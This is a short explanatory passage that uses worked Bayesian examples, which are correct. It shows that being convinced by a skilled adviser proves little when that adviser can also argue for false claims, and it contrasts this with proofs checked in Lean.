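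Suppose you think a claim is 50% likely to be true, and an adviser can make a convincing case for 90% of true claims and 60% of false ones. If the case convinces you, the claim's probability should rise to only 60%. If a more skilful adviser can do this for 99% of true claims and 95% of false ones, it should rise to only 51%. The better an adviser is at arguing for false claims, the less you learn from being convinced. A proof checked in Lean avoids this problem because persuasive writing doesn't affect the checking program.
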